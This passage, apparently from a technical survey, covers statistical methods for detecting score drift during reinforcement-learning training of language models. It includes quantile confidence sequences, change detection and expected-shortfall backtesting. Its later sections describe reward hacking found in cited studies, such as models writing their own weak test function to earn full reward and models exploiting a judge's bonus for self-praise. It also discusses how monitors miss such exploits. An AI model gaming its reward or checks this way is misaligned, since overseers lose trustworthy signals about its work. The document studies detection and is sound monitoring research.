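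A test that counts grades of 1 and 2 and compares their frequency with their actual normal rate of 0.4% gains evidence from the start. It would still need about 3,300 scores to detect the rise to 0.99%, because such low grades are rare. Ten grades allow only nine cut-offs, and averaging the evidence from all nine, as described earlier, loses at most 2.2 nats compared with using the best one.

Howard and Ramdas's guarantee holds for any scores that can be ordered, even when some are tied. Their proof counts each score equal to the quantile as a fraction of a bad score, chosen so that the expected count stays at p. In the example, a 3 counts as 0.55 of a bad score. But the bounds are grades, so they can't show a change smaller than one grade.

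### Confidence sequences for a quantile

An ordinary 95% confidence interval is valid for one look at the data. A confidence sequence gives a new interval after every score, and with 95% probability all of them contain the true value. Howard and Ramdas's intervals for a quantile run from one observed score to another. After t scores, with an error probability α, the engineer calculates

ℓ = (1.4 × ln ln(2.1t) + ln(10/α)) / t

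r = 1.5 × √(p(1 − p)ℓ) + 0.8ℓ.

The interval runs from the sample quantile at p − r to the sample quantile at p + r. Computing it doesn't require estimating the density f(q).

The formula comes from treating whether each score falls below the true quantile as a coin flip, then applying Ville's inequality to a bet on those flips. To cover an endless stream, the proof divides it into stretches, each about twice as long as the last, and gives each stretch part of the error probability. The number of stretches grows with log t, so the correction for checking at every step grows only with log log t.

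If the run has no drift, ℓ is 0.0064 after all 1,280 Hindi scores. The table is based on the assumption that the scores are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of 0.70 and a standard deviation of 0.2.

| Quantile | r (percentage points) | Sample quantiles used | Typical interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6.5 | 43.5% to 56.5% | 0.67 to 0.73 |
| 5% | 3.1 | 1.9% to 8.1% | 0.28 to 0.42 |
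| 1% | 1.7 | None to 2.7% | 0 to 0.31 |

For quantiles further into the tail, r is smaller in percentage points but larger relative to p. At the 1% quantile r exceeds p, so even the whole run gives no lower bound. The formula needs about 570 scores to give a lower bound for the 5% quantile and about 3,000 for the 1% quantile, roughly ten times the limits of 59 and 299. Darling and Robbins's 1967 bound does not depend on p, and it is almost as tight as this one at the median but much looser near the ends.

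A single look at the end of the run would bound the 5% quantile between the sample quantiles at 3.8% and 6.2%. The interval from the formula is 2.6 times as wide in percentage points. Much of the extra width comes from using a closed formula. Howard and Ramdas also give a version that is solved numerically and can be tuned to a planned sample size. Tuned to 1,280 scores, it runs from 3.3% to 7.0%, about one and a half times as wide as the single look. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2021), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, report a similar result for means, with one method staying within twice the ordinary width as the sample grows 100,000-fold. The tuned version loosens quickly below half the planned sample size, so Howard and Ramdas suggest planning for the smallest sample at which the engineer wants a conclusion.

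These intervals assume independent scores from one distribution, but 16 answers to the same prompt are not independent. *Anytime-valid inference for time series via self-normalization* (2026) describes the theory for quantities such as quantiles as largely undeveloped under general dependence between samples. If the cut-off is known, the engineer can again treat each prompt as one observation, using its share of bad answers. That share normally averages at most 5%, so the bets on bounded scores described earlier apply to it, even if answers to the same prompt are correlated.

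### From a confidence sequence to a drift alarm

*Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (Shekhar and Ramdas, 2023) turns any confidence sequence into a drift alarm. The method runs one sequence forwards from the first sample and, each time a new sample arrives, runs another backwards from that sample. The alarm sounds when the intervals have no value in common, because then no single value of the quantile is consistent with all the data. Running a sequence backwards typically requires independent samples.

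Their later paper, *Reducing sequential change detection to sequential estimation* (2023), removes that requirement by starting a new forward sequence at every sample. The alarm again sounds when the intervals have no value in common. If each sequence has an error probability of α, the average run length is at least 1/α, about twice the earlier guarantee. To limit the false alarm probability over an endless run to α, they give the n-th sequence an error probability of 6α/(π²n²). In a run of known length, α can be split equally as before, so each of the 1,280 sequences gets 0.05/1,280.

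If the normal 5% quantile is known to be 0.37, the engineer needs only the upper bound of each sequence. The alarm sounds when more than 5% plus r of the scores since some starting point are below 0.37. After a drop of half a standard deviation, 12.6% of scores are below 0.37, so r must shrink to 7.6 percentage points before the alarm sounds. That takes about 530 scores, or 206 steps. A Bernoulli CUSUM set for exactly this drop takes 230 scores.

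Restarting can take longer to detect a drop than running a single confidence sequence from the first score. If the drop comes halfway through the run, the single sequence would detect it after about 470 changed scores. It includes 640 scores from before the drop, but it uses the whole error probability, which restarting divides among 1,280 sequences. For a drop twice as large, restarting is faster, needing 118 changed scores where the single sequence needs 148.

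Collecting a baseline in advance matters more here than for the mean. If the normal quantile is unknown, the alarm can sound for a drop only after an older sequence has produced a lower bound. With an error probability of 0.05/1,280, the formula gives no lower bound on the 5% quantile until about 1,090 normal scores have arrived, which leaves about 190 in the run.

### Tests on the whole distribution

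Drift may also appear at a quantile that the engineer didn't choose to watch. Howard and Ramdas give a confidence band that covers every quantile at every moment. After 1,280 scores, it extends 7.7 percentage points on either side, about twice the width of the standard band for a single look. The simplest version is equally wide everywhere, so it is of little use in the tail. It gives no lower bound on the 5% quantile until about 3,000 scores, or on the 1% quantile until about 78,000. Howard and Ramdas also describe a version that is narrower near the ends.

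*Anytime Valid Confidence Bands for Distribution Functions* (Hultberg, Zachariah and Ribeiro, 2026) constructs a confidence band without assuming that scores are independent or come from one distribution. Each new score splits the interval between the nearest earlier scores on either side of it. The band's width at any level depends on how many times the interval around that level has been split. For independent scores, this count grows only with the logarithm of the number of scores. After 1,280 such scores, there would be about 12 splits near the 5% quantile, and the simplest version of the band would extend roughly 8 percentage points either side.

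The band estimates the average of all the distributions so far, each conditional on the scores before it. A drop that begins halfway through the run therefore shows up at only half its size by the end. The band remains valid when answers are correlated, but it then describes the Hindi prompts that were drawn, not Hindi prompts in general.

Other methods test for a change directly. In *Monitoring for a change point in a sequence of distributions*, Horváth, Kokoszka and Wang (2021) calculate all the quantiles of each period's observations and measure their squared distance from the average quantiles of a training sample. They signal a change when the accumulated distance departs too far from its usual level. They tried this on the daily returns of the roughly 500 stocks in the S&P 500. With 2014 to 2018 as the training sample, the method signalled a change on 9 March 2020, when falling share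 prices at the start of the pandemic first halted trading.

Their simulations use 500 observations per period, 500 or 1,250 training periods and 750 to 2,500 monitored periods. For the skewed, heavy-tailed scores modelled on stock returns, their recommended settings gave a false alarm rate over 750 monitored periods of 4.4% with 500 training periods and 2.1% with 1,250, against a target of 5%. With 500 training periods, the test detected a moderate thickening of the tails in 84% of runs when it was present from the start of monitoring. Each run had up to 375,000 monitored observations, almost 300 times as many as the Hindi slice supplies.

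Using 100 observations per period instead of 500 reduced power only slightly, but Horváth and colleagues write that the number cannot be too small. One of their theorems formally covers any fixed number, even two or three. It limits false alarms when the training sample is long, but it doesn't make it possible to estimate a tail quantile from two scores. With two scores per period, the lower one stands in for every quantile below the median, and the distance covers only the range from the 25% to the 75% quantile. The theorems in which the observed quantiles approach the true ones require the number of scores per period to grow without limit.

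The Hindi slice also violates the assumption that every period has the same number of independent observations, since 85% of steps have no scores and the rest have at least 16 correlated ones. Pooling about 39 steps would give 100 scores per period, but the run would then have only about 13 periods, and a training sample of 500 such periods would require 50,000 scores. The recommended weighting is also a problem for monitoring the tail, because it gives the 1% quantile 1/25 of the median's weight. It was chosen because equal weights caused too many false alarms with heavy-tailed data.

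A test can avoid periods by tracking the share of scores below each of several cut-offs. Holmes, Kojadinovic and Verhoijsen, in *Multi-purpose open-end monitoring procedures for multivariate observations*, use evenly spaced quantiles of a baseline sample as cut-offs. After each new observation, they compare the shares before and after every possible change point. For each setting, they simulated 1,000 streams of 5,000 observations with no change, using a target false alarm rate of 5%. These are the false alarm rates for independent normal observations.

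| Baseline observations | 2 cut-offs | 5 cut-offs | 10 cut-offs | 20 cut-offs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 4.1% | 6.2% | 10.4% | 29.7% |
| 400 | 2.5% | 3.1% | 6.0% | 9.0% |
| 800 | 1.7% | 1.6% | 2.7% | 2.1% |
| 1,600 | 1.0% | 1.2% | 1.0% | 1.6% |

Holmes and colleagues attribute the excess false alarms to the difficulty of estimating how the shares vary together, which for 20 cut-offs requires a 20 × 20 covariance matrix. Error in the estimated cut-offs does not explain the excess, because using the true quantiles instead raised the false alarm rate to 61.3% with 200 baseline observations and 20 cut-offs. Strong correlation between successive observations also raised the rate. With a correlation of 0.7 and a baseline of 200, even two cut-offs gave 15.1% false alarms.

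With even spacing, the lowest of 20 cut-offs is the 4.8% quantile, so watching the worst 5% requires about 20 cut-offs and, on these figures, a baseline of around 800 independent scores. Reaching the 1% quantile would take 99 cut-offs. The method also allows uneven spacing, so an engineer can place a few cut-offs in the tail. Using more cut-offs slightly reduced the power to detect a shift in the mean and increased the power to detect a change in spread.

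Their test can run indefinitely, which a training run doesn't need. *Nonparametric sequential change-point detection for multivariate time series* (2020) describes a related test that stops after a fixed number of observations, set in advance. In principle, it can detect any change in the distribution if the baseline and the monitoring period both contain enough observations.

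## Testing how bad the worst scores are

The expected shortfall, the average score within the tail, falls when scores that are already bad get worse, whereas counts and quantiles stay the same. The table gives invented scores for the worst five of 100 Hindi answers, with the cut-off at 0.37 as before.

| | Worst five scores | Scores below 0.37 | 5% quantile | Expected shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
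| Before | 0.36, 0.33, 0.30, 0.26, 0.19 | 5 | 0.37 | 0.288 |
| After | 0.35, 0.29, 0.23, 0.15, 0.01 | 5 | 0.37 | 0.206 |

A bad score's depth is its distance below the cut-off. The average depth doubles from 0.082 to 0.164, but the average of all 100 scores falls by only 0.004. A CUSUM on the average score would need nearly 50,000 scores to detect that fall.

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, train models to raise the expected shortfall of their rewards, and use a formula for it that also helps with testing. For a tail share p, pick any cut-off c and calculate

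c − (average of max(c − score, 0)) / p.

This expression is largest when c is the p-quantile, and its value there is the expected shortfall. In the first row of the table, the depths add up to 0.41 over 100 scores, an average of 0.0041, so the formula gives 0.37 − 0.0041/0.05 = 0.288.

### Betting on the depth of bad scores

Banks have to forecast the expected shortfall of their trading losses, and regulators want to know if the forecasts are too optimistic. Wang, Wang and Ziegel introduced a sequential check called e-backtesting, which *On E-Backtesting* (Oestmann and Dickhaus, 2026) describes and extends. It is an e-process, the kind of bet against normal behaviour used earlier for averages, but its winnings depend on how severe a bad outcome is.

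In finance large losses are bad, and in training low scores are, so the translation only needs a change of sign. If q is the normal quantile and s the normal expected shortfall, the statistic for a score x is

e = max(q − x, 0) / (p × (q − s)).

With q = 0.37, s = 0.288 and p = 0.05, the denominator is 0.0041. The statistic is 0 for any score of 0.37 or more, 20 for a score of 0.288, and 88 for a score of 0.01. Without drift, 5% of scores are in the tail and the statistic averages 20 there, so its overall average is 1. If the average depth below q doubles, the overall average becomes 2.

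The bettor starts with a stake of 1 and multiplies it after each score by 1 − λ + λe, where λ is the fraction of the stake at risk. With λ = 0.02, a good score multiplies the stake by 0.98, a score of 0.288 by 1.38 and a score of 0.01 by 2.74. A hundred scores like those in the first row of the table shrink the stake by about a third, while a hundred like those in the second row double it. By Ville's inequality, raising an alarm when the stake reaches 1/α keeps the probability of a false alarm at or below α, so a 5% limit on false alarms requires a threshold of 20.

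Any λ chosen before the score arrives keeps this guarantee, but a poor choice makes the test slow. The usual rule is to pick the λ that would have made the stake grow fastest on the data so far. Oestmann and Dickhaus approximate it by the sum of (e − 1) divided by the sum of (e − 1)², limited to a range that starts at zero. This rule works less well when drift begins late, because the normal scores before it keep λ small. In one of their simulations, the spread of losses rose and fell while the forecasts stayed fixed. The stake reached a threshold of 20 in 2.8% of series when λ was based on all past observations, and in 18.8% when it was based on only the last 50.

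### Which assumptions carry over

The test doesn't require a model of the distribution or independent scores, but the forecasts must hold given everything seen so far. Betting separately on 16 answers to one hard prompt breaks this condition, as it did for bets on the average. The engineer therefore again has to bet once per prompt, using the statistic's average over the 16 answers, which leaves only 80 bets for the Hindi slice.

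A bank issues a new forecast every day, but in a training run q and s would usually come from the starting model and stay fixed. With these fixed values, the test checks whether the average depth, counting good scores as zero, has risen above 0.0041. Either more bad scores or deeper ones can raise this average, so after an alarm the engineer should also check the number of bad scores.

Estimating the normal depth requires a large baseline. If baseline scores are independent and follow a normal distribution, 2,000 of them estimate the normal depth of 0.0041 with a standard error of about 13%, because only about 100 fall below the cut-off. As with counts, the engineer can use an upper confidence limit instead of the estimate.

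Testing how bad the worst scores are is easier when scores are bounded. Oestmann and Dickhaus prove that no number of observations guarantees detection of a bank's extra risk for every loss distribution, since that risk may lie in a loss too rare to appear in the sample. A score between 0 and 1, however, can't be more than 0.37 below the cut-off of 0.37. The average depth can therefore double only if at least 2.2% of answers score below the cut-off, and a few dozen independent scores will probably include some of them.

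### When the normal quantile is unknown

Wang and Yu (2026) show in *E-Backtesting Expected Shortfall without Value-at-Risk Forecasts under Time-series Models* that the guarantee no longer holds when the statistic uses an estimated quantile (called value-at-risk in finance). If the shortfall is right but the estimated quantile is too high or too low, the statistic averages more than 1 even without drift, because the formula above reaches its maximum only at the true quantile.

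Even a small excess can matter. For normally distributed Hindi scores, a cut-off of 0.40 instead of 0.37 raises the average of the statistic to about 1.04. With λ = 0.02, the expected stake can then grow to nearly 3 over 1,280 scores, which weakens the guarantee from 5% to about 15%.

Another option is to count scores below the shortfall forecast itself, which requires no quantile because at most 5% of scores are normally that low. But this count misses bad answers that get worse without becoming more frequent, which is the change a shortfall test is meant to detect.

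Wang and Yu's solution is to keep a separate stake for every plausible quantile and report the smallest. If the true quantile is among the candidates, the smallest stake can't exceed the stake for the true one, so the false alarm guarantee survives. Their first version assumes independent scores from one distribution. Translated to rewards, it works as follows:

- A baseline sample gives an upper confidence bound on the quantile, with a 0.1% chance of error.
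- The candidates are all cut-offs from the shortfall forecast up to that bound.
- The method caps the smallest stake at 40 and divides it by 1.04, which pays for the possible error in the bound.

They tested this on the worst 2.5% of outcomes, with 200 baseline observations and a forecast that understated the shortfall by 10%. If scores on the Hindi scale were normally distributed, that would mean forecasting an average of 0.28 for the worst 2.5% when the true average is 0.23. The table gives the share of 1,000 simulated series in which the stake reached 10, a threshold that limits false alarms to 10%.

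| Observations after the baseline | Normal losses | Heavy-tailed losses |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 15% | 2% |
| 500 | 43% | 4% |
| 1,000 | 73% | 10% |

The heavy-tailed losses follow a t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, which occasionally produces very large values. These values make the size of the tail vary so much between samples that a 10% error is hard to detect.

The second version is for financial series, where the typical level and spread change from day to day. It takes the smallest stake over all quantiles and also over all parameters of a standard model of such changes. Wang and Yu also compared known and unknown quantiles on independent normal losses. With the same bets, 500 observations and the model's parameters known, 57% of series reached 10 when the quantile was known and 37% when it wasn't.

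In a test on daily losses of the NASDAQ index starting in January 2005, the second version's stake reached 10 on trading day 363 for shortfall forecasts that assumed normally distributed shocks. Three methods that also use quantile forecasts took between 480 and 714 days. The first version looks more suitable for a training run, because when prompts are drawn at random there is little reason to expect one score to depend on the previous one in the way the financial model assumes.

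### How many scores the test needs

Oestmann and Dickhaus simulated the method with quantile forecasts to find out how much data it needs. Each setting had 1,000 simulated series of at most 6,000 observations, and the forecasts were wrong from the first observation. The table shows how many observations it took for 80% of the series to reach a threshold of 20.

| Tail | Type of distribution | Error in the forecast | Observations |
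|---|---|---|---|
| Worst 5% | Normal | Average depth at 0.5 of the truth | 1,223 |
| Worst 5% | Normal | Average depth at 0.6 of the truth | 2,089 |
| Worst 1% | Normal | Average depth at 0.5 of the truth | More than 6,000 |
| Worst 1% | Light tail | Quantile and shortfall at 0.6 of the truth | 1,297 |
| Worst 1% | Heavy tail | Quantile and shortfall at 0.6 of the truth | 2,090 |
| Worst 1% | Heavy tail | Quantile and shortfall at 0.8 of the truth | More than 6,000 |
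| Worst 0.1% | Heavy tail | Average depth at 0.1 of the truth | More than 6,000 |

The light tail has a shape parameter of −0.2 and the heavy tail has one of 0.2 (explained below). For both, risk is measured from the level that 5% of losses exceed. The forecast quantile was correct in the rows that mention only depth.

Only about six of the 6,000 observations land in the worst 0.1%, which helps explain the surprising result in the last row, where the bad outcomes were ten times as deep as forecast. All the other observations shrink the stake or leave it unchanged, and the bet has to be learned from the same six.

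The Hindi slice has 1,280 scores in the whole run. That is just enough to detect the change in the table's first row, a doubling of the average depth in the worst 5%, if the change is present from the first score and the scores are independent. If the answers are correlated, 1,280 rollouts may be equivalent to only a few hundred independent ones, which is too few for any row of the table. The worst 0.1% of the slice would contain one or two rollouts. Changes across all prompts together are much easier to detect, since the run produces 6,000 rollouts in 24 steps.

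The worst 5% needs fewer observations than the worst 1% because good scores carry no information about depth. Oestmann and Dickhaus work out a most favourable case, in which all bad scores are equally deep. If the forecast depth is a fraction r of the truth, the best bet multiplies the stake by 1/r at each bad score. Averaged over good and bad scores, the stake grows by about

p × (ln(1/r) − (1 − r)) nats per score.

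For small errors this is roughly p × (1 − r)²/2. Testing the worst 1% therefore takes about five times as many scores as testing the worst 5%, and halving the error quadruples the number needed. With p = 0.05 and r = 0.5, simulations of this case reached 80% power after 462 scores. With normally distributed scores, the test needs 1,223 because the bad scores vary in how bad they are and the bettor has to learn λ.

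Lowering the alarm threshold from 20 to 3.5 would cut the 1,223 observations to 722 and the 2,090 to 1,258. When the forecasts were correct, the stake reached 20 in only 0.16% of simulated normal series of 1,000 observations, and it reached 3.5 in 3.7% of them. Ville's inequality no longer gives a 5% guarantee at 3.5, so the engineer would have to check the false alarm rate on simulated scores.

So far we have assumed that the drift was present from the start. If it can begin at any point, the engineer restarts the bet at every score and the threshold rises to 25,600 (10.15 nats), as for other e-detectors. Suppose the depths are exponentially distributed and their average doubles.

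| Test | Nats per score | Expected scores needed |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on depth, with the best fixed λ | 0.0059 | 1,700 |
| Count of scores below the old 1% quantile | 0.0057 | 1,800 |
| Likelihood ratio for exponential depths | 0.0153 | 660 |

The bet on depth needs almost as many scores as a plain count with a lower cut-off, and both need more than the run has. The bet's advantage is that the engineer doesn't have to decide in advance how low "very bad" is. The likelihood ratio needs far fewer scores, but only because it assumes the shape of the tail.

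### Extrapolating from bad scores to worse ones

Extreme value theory gives a reason to assume a shape. For a wide range of distributions, depths below a sufficiently low cut-off approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution, in which the chance that a depth exceeds y is

(1 + ξy/β)^(−1/ξ).

β sets the scale and ξ the shape. When ξ is zero, the formula becomes the exponential distribution. A positive ξ gives a heavy tail, and a negative ξ gives a tail that ends at a fixed depth. Scores that can't go below 0 can't have a positive ξ in the limit, so the light-tailed row of the table is the closer guide for the running example. Raw reward model outputs often have no lower bound, so they can have a heavy tail.

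An engineer can fit the two parameters to moderately bad scores and use them to estimate how low the very worst will be. In the Hindi tail, for example, 5% of scores fall below 0.37, by an average of 0.082. The estimated 0.1% quantile is 0.10 if ξ is −0.2, 0.05 if ξ is zero, and slightly below zero, which is impossible on this scale, if ξ is 0.2. Even if the slice's 64 tail rollouts were independent, the standard error of ξ would be about 0.12, so they are barely enough to distinguish these cases.

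A wrong shape can also go unnoticed for a long time. Oestmann and Dickhaus simulated a forecaster who used the correct scale but assumed a shape of ξ = 0 when the true value was 0.2. At a threshold of 20, detecting the error with 80% power took more than 6,000 observations for both the worst 1% and the worst 0.1%. When the forecaster assumed −0.2, it took about 2,000.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) extrapolate over prompts instead of scores. For each prompt, they measure the probability that the model's output shows some unwanted behaviour, such as giving instructions for making a dangerous substance. This probability is informative even when no sampled output shows the behaviour. They transform each probability p into −ln(−ln p), take the ten highest values in a small test set, and plot them against the logarithm of the share of prompts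 with values at least as high. According to extreme value theory, the points should lie near a straight line, which they extend to forecast the highest probability among many more prompts.

The main tests used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast what would happen with 10,000 or more. The comparison method fitted a log-normal distribution to all the prompts instead of a line to the top ten. The table shows average absolute errors in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means a forecast was too high or too low by a factor of ten.

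| Forecast | Line through the top ten | Log-normal fit |
|---|---|---|
| Highest probability for any prompt | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of prompts above a set probability | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.31 to 4.04 |
| Chance of at least one harmful output, from 1,000 prompts | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The log-normal fit does badly because it depends mostly on ordinary prompts, which provide little information about the extremes. It also underestimated the highest probability in 72% of forecasts, compared with 34% for the line. Still, an error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of 50. A forecast with that error may be good enough to decide whether a behaviour deserves a closer look, but it is far too coarse to show that a tail has become twice as bad.

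A training log is also a poor source of data for this method. Jones and colleagues mostly calculated the probability of one specific output directly from the model. When they estimated probabilities by sampling, they needed 100 to 500 outputs per prompt. If a prompt has a 1% chance of a disastrous answer, there is about an 85% chance that 16 rollouts will include none. With only 80 Hindi prompts in the run, the top ten would be an eighth of them, which is too large a share to be an extreme tail.

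These forecasts all assume that future prompts and answers come from the same distribution as those in the sample. In a training run, the model changes at every step, so the distribution of answers can shift. Jones and colleagues did not study such shifts, though they suggest refitting the line as new data arrive. Refitting can track a tail that gets worse gradually, because the moderately bad scores move too.

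A curve fitted to past scores can't predict a new kind of failure. Suppose that halfway through the run the model learns a habit that makes one Hindi answer in 500 score zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The 0.1% quantile drops to zero at once, but a curve fitted to the scores from the first half will still predict about 0.08 if those scores were normally distributed. Even if the failures were independent, there would be a 28% chance that none of the remaining 640 answers showed the habit, unless someone sampled specifically to find it.

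## Drift that grows while the baseline moves

Most of the tests so far assume that scores stay stable until a sudden change. A training run breaks this assumption from the first step because it is meant to raise scores. The mix of prompts also varies, and damage often builds up over many steps.

### Why scores move without any damage

In *Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal* (2026), a small model learned from rewards given by a frozen judge model. The reward depended on the probability the judge assigned to having written the answer itself. Over training, this probability rose from 66% to 78% on database queries and from 17.6% to 22.3% on commonsense questions. Accuracy on held-out questions did not improve linearly; in all four subjects, more than half of the final gain came within the first 500 updates.

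If the average score rises and the baseline isn't updated, a CUSUM can miss a later drop. Suppose the average Hindi score climbs from 0.70 to 0.80 in the first half of the run and then drops back to 0.70. The drop is half a standard deviation, which a CUSUM would normally detect in about 32 steps if the scores are independent. But a CUSUM with its baseline still at 0.70 accumulates no evidence of the drop, because the average never falls below that baseline.

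The order of the prompts also affects the average score. Some runs by Deng and colleagues started with easy prompts and ended with hard ones, which lowers the average even if the model stays the same. Random order still causes swings, but smaller ones. Agnihotri and Kapoor gave several runs the same prompts in the same order, and the runs' accuracy rose and fell together from batch to batch. An engineer with the log of an earlier run on the same prompt order could subtract those shared swings.

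*Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) found that reward hacking, in which a system exploits a flaw in its reward, emerged gradually in 67% of cases among reinforcement learning agents, suddenly in 24% and intermittently in 9%. These proportions may not carry over to language models, but *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026) also found that hacking tends to emerge gradually before it dominates.

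### How long a gradual drop takes to detect

Liang, Tartakovsky and Veeravalli (2021) extend the theory of detection delay to changes that keep growing or fading in *Quickest Change Detection with Non-Stationary Post-Change Observations*. Each new sample carries a different amount of information, so they add up the Kullback–Leibler divergences of the individual samples. To first order, the shortest possible worst-case delay is the time this sum takes to reach the evidence threshold.

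Suppose the average Hindi score falls by c standard deviations per step. After T steps, the expected evidence from 2.56 independent scores per step is about

2.56 × c² × T³ / 6 nats.

If the drop reaches half a standard deviation after 100 steps, the sum crosses 10.15 nats near step 98. If the drop takes the whole run to reach that size, the sum crosses near step 288, when the average has fallen by 0.29 standard deviations. With this slower drop and a correlation of 0.3 between answers to the same prompt, the sum doesn't cross until around step 457.

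These figures assume that the path of the decline is known. *A Change Dynamic Model for the Online Detection of Gradual Change* (2022) warns that methods which compare the data with one fixed post-change model can detect a gradual change late or miss it. *Robust Quickest Change Detection in Non-Stationary Processes* (2023) develops tests for changes whose path varies over time and is only partly known.

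A test can also miss a change that fades. If the information per sample shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of samples since the change, the total information grows only with the logarithm of n. Liang and colleagues' guarantee then no longer holds, and they expect any test to perform very poorly.

### Fitting a trend

One way to handle a moving baseline is to fit a trend to the early scores and test later scores against its continuation. Statisticians have monitored fitted linear models in this way since the 1990s. With a rare slice, we estimate the slope from few scores, and any error in it makes the line less accurate the further we extend it. In the running example, a straight line fitted to the first 100 steps uses about 256 Hindi scores. At step 300, its standard error is 0.54 standard deviations, or 0.11 points, even if those scores are independent. The drop we want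 to find could be smaller than that.

A line fitted to all 25,600 rollouts from the same steps would have a tenth of this error, but it would describe the average prompt. If progress later slows, as it did with the frozen judge, the line also predicts scores that are too high, and the test raises false alarms. Refitting the trend during the run prevents these false alarms, but the refitted line follows slow damage as readily as slow progress.

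### Allowing for a tolerance

Another approach is to ignore small changes. In *Monitoring Time Series for Relevant Changes*, Bastian, Kutta and colleagues (2025) test whether the average stays within a stated distance of its baseline, however often it moves inside that range. They argue that real series always change a little, so a test with zero tolerance will eventually raise an alarm.

The paper's example is the blood glucose of a volunteer with type 1 diabetes, measured about every five minutes for 50 hours. The first 100 readings, taken overnight without meals, served as the baseline. Four standard methods raised an alarm before any reading had left the range of 4 to 12 millimoles per litre. The new method, with a tolerance of 4 millimoles per litre, raised no alarm.

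The method first compares neighbouring windows of many lengths to look for every point where the average changed. It then checks whether any segment between two changes lies too far from the baseline. The false alarm probability is hard to control because it depends on how the average will move within the permitted range. Bastian and colleagues therefore plan for the worst case and relax the threshold as data arrive.

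For a training run, a one-sided tolerance is simpler. The engineer can let scores rise freely and count any average of at least 0.65, instead of 0.70, as normal. The bets on bounded scores described earlier then work unchanged. *Non-Parametric Quickest Mean Change Detection* (2021) gives a related CUSUM for pre-drift distributions that vary within a stated class.

The tolerance makes real damage slower to detect, because only the part of the drop beyond it counts as evidence. With normally distributed scores and a tolerance of 0.05, detecting a drop from 0.70 to 0.60 takes about 325 independent scores, compared with 81 without the tolerance. If the model has first improved to 0.80, its score can fall by 0.15 before any of the drop counts as evidence.

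### How a baseline absorbs drift

Updating the baseline to follow the model's progress can hide a slow decline. Suppose a test compares the last 50 steps with the 100 steps before them, and Hindi scores fall by 0.001 standard deviations per step. The centres of the two windows are 75 steps apart, so their averages differ by 0.075 standard deviations. That gap stays the same for the rest of the run while the total decline grows to 0.5 standard deviations. The standard error of the gap is about 0.11, so the test will almost certainly miss the decline.

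A fixed baseline avoids this problem only if it ends before the damage begins. If an exploit initially appears in 0.1% of answers by accident and its share doubles every 20 steps from the start of the run, its average share over the first 60 steps is 0.34%. A test that uses those steps as its baseline therefore treats more than three times the original rate as normal. A shorter baseline would contain less of the exploit, but its random error would be larger, which, as shown earlier, raises the number of later scores needed. Scores collected before the first update avoid the contamination.

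### Comparing two scores for the same rollout

The engineer can also give each rollout a second score, from a reference judge that plays no part in training, and test the difference. A harder prompt or a better model tends to move both scores together, so much of that movement cancels. If the two scores each have a standard deviation of 0.2 and a correlation of 0.9, their difference has a standard deviation of only

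0.2 × √(2 × (1 − 0.9)) = 0.089.

If the training judge starts to overrate answers by 0.05 points, it takes about 65 independent scores to detect the change in the difference. Detecting a shift of that size in the training score alone takes 325, and wouldn't show whether the model had improved or had learned to write answers that the judge overrates.

In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove that a monitor needs information from outside the training logs to detect wrong answers that the checker accepts. They consider a checker that accepts every correct answer and also some wrong ones. This checker gives the same rewards in a world where all accepted answers are correct as in one where some are wrong, so training proceeds in the same way and the logs have the same distribution. A monitor that uses only those logs therefore raises alarms with the same probability in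 both worlds, so its chance of detecting accepted errors equals its false alarm probability, however complete the logs are.

Agnihotri and Kapoor trained a model on mathematics with a judge built by their own company, and logged whether each answer was actually correct. Over 100 steps, the true accuracy rose while the average reward stayed between 0.04 and 0.06 below it. A test on the reward alone would have found a change, but the difference between reward and accuracy gave no sign of hacking.

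However, the normal difference depends on the prompts. In a separate run on problems that the starting model mostly failed, the same judge gave an average reward of 0.28 when the true accuracy was 0.17. A shift towards harder prompts could therefore move the difference from about −0.05 to +0.11 without any exploit, so the engineer should compare prompts of similar difficulty.

In a rare slice, even a stable difference is hard to measure. The squared error reported for that judge implies that the difference for a single answer varies by about 0.28. The average difference over ten steps, with 256 independent answers each, has a random error of about 0.005. For the 26 Hindi answers in those ten steps, the random error is 0.055, as large as the gap itself.

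The difference between the two judges' scores also doesn't show a decline that lowers both equally. If the model's Hindi really gets worse and both scores fall by 0.10, the difference stays the same. Comparing the model's answers to each prompt with the starting model's answers, as described under pooling, would reveal that decline.

### How fast exploits spread

Training can make an exploit grow faster as it becomes more common. Moya and colleagues study the share q of accepted answers that are wrong. In their model of training, the logarithm of q/(1 − q) changes at a rate proportional to the sum of two terms. The first grows with q, because wrong answers contribute to the update in proportion to their share. The second measures whether learning to give correct answers also makes wrong but accepted answers more likely, and q shrinks if this term is negative enough.

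Deng and colleagues recorded 325 runs in which small models learned to write code in environments with a loophole. In most of them, a model could earn full reward by writing its own weak version of the test function. They define onset as the first step at which at least half of the rollouts exploit the loophole.

The initial rate of hacking predicted its onset poorly, since some models that hacked more before training reached onset later. Changing the learning rate, the order of prompts or the number of rollouts per prompt also moved the onset, and it varied widely even between runs with identical settings. When Deng and colleagues used five runs to predict the median onset of five others, the error averaged 23.5% over eight training set-ups and reached 45% in one.

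SimHack is a simulator that learns from ten runs of a smaller model how hacking spreads between prompts. Its average error across eight set-ups was 11.3%. In one set-up, both SimHack and the method it was compared with have zero error, probably because the runs never reached onset and were all assigned the final step. Without that set-up, the average error is 12.9% for SimHack and 26.9% for the other method.

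Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, track exploits of a judge model in an environment called CHERRL. One judge gives a clean score, and another adds a bonus of 0.5 whenever an answer has a chosen feature, such as self-praise. The training score is the sum of the two, so subtracting the clean score from it shows how often the model earns the bonus.

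They tried four features on each of two tasks, and the model learned to exploit six of the eight combinations. They date the onset to when the average difference and the frequency of the feature among high-scoring answers each pass a threshold, using 12 pairs of thresholds. The table gives the most frequent onset and the range. Its last column gives the estimate of a detection agent, a language model that reads the training log.

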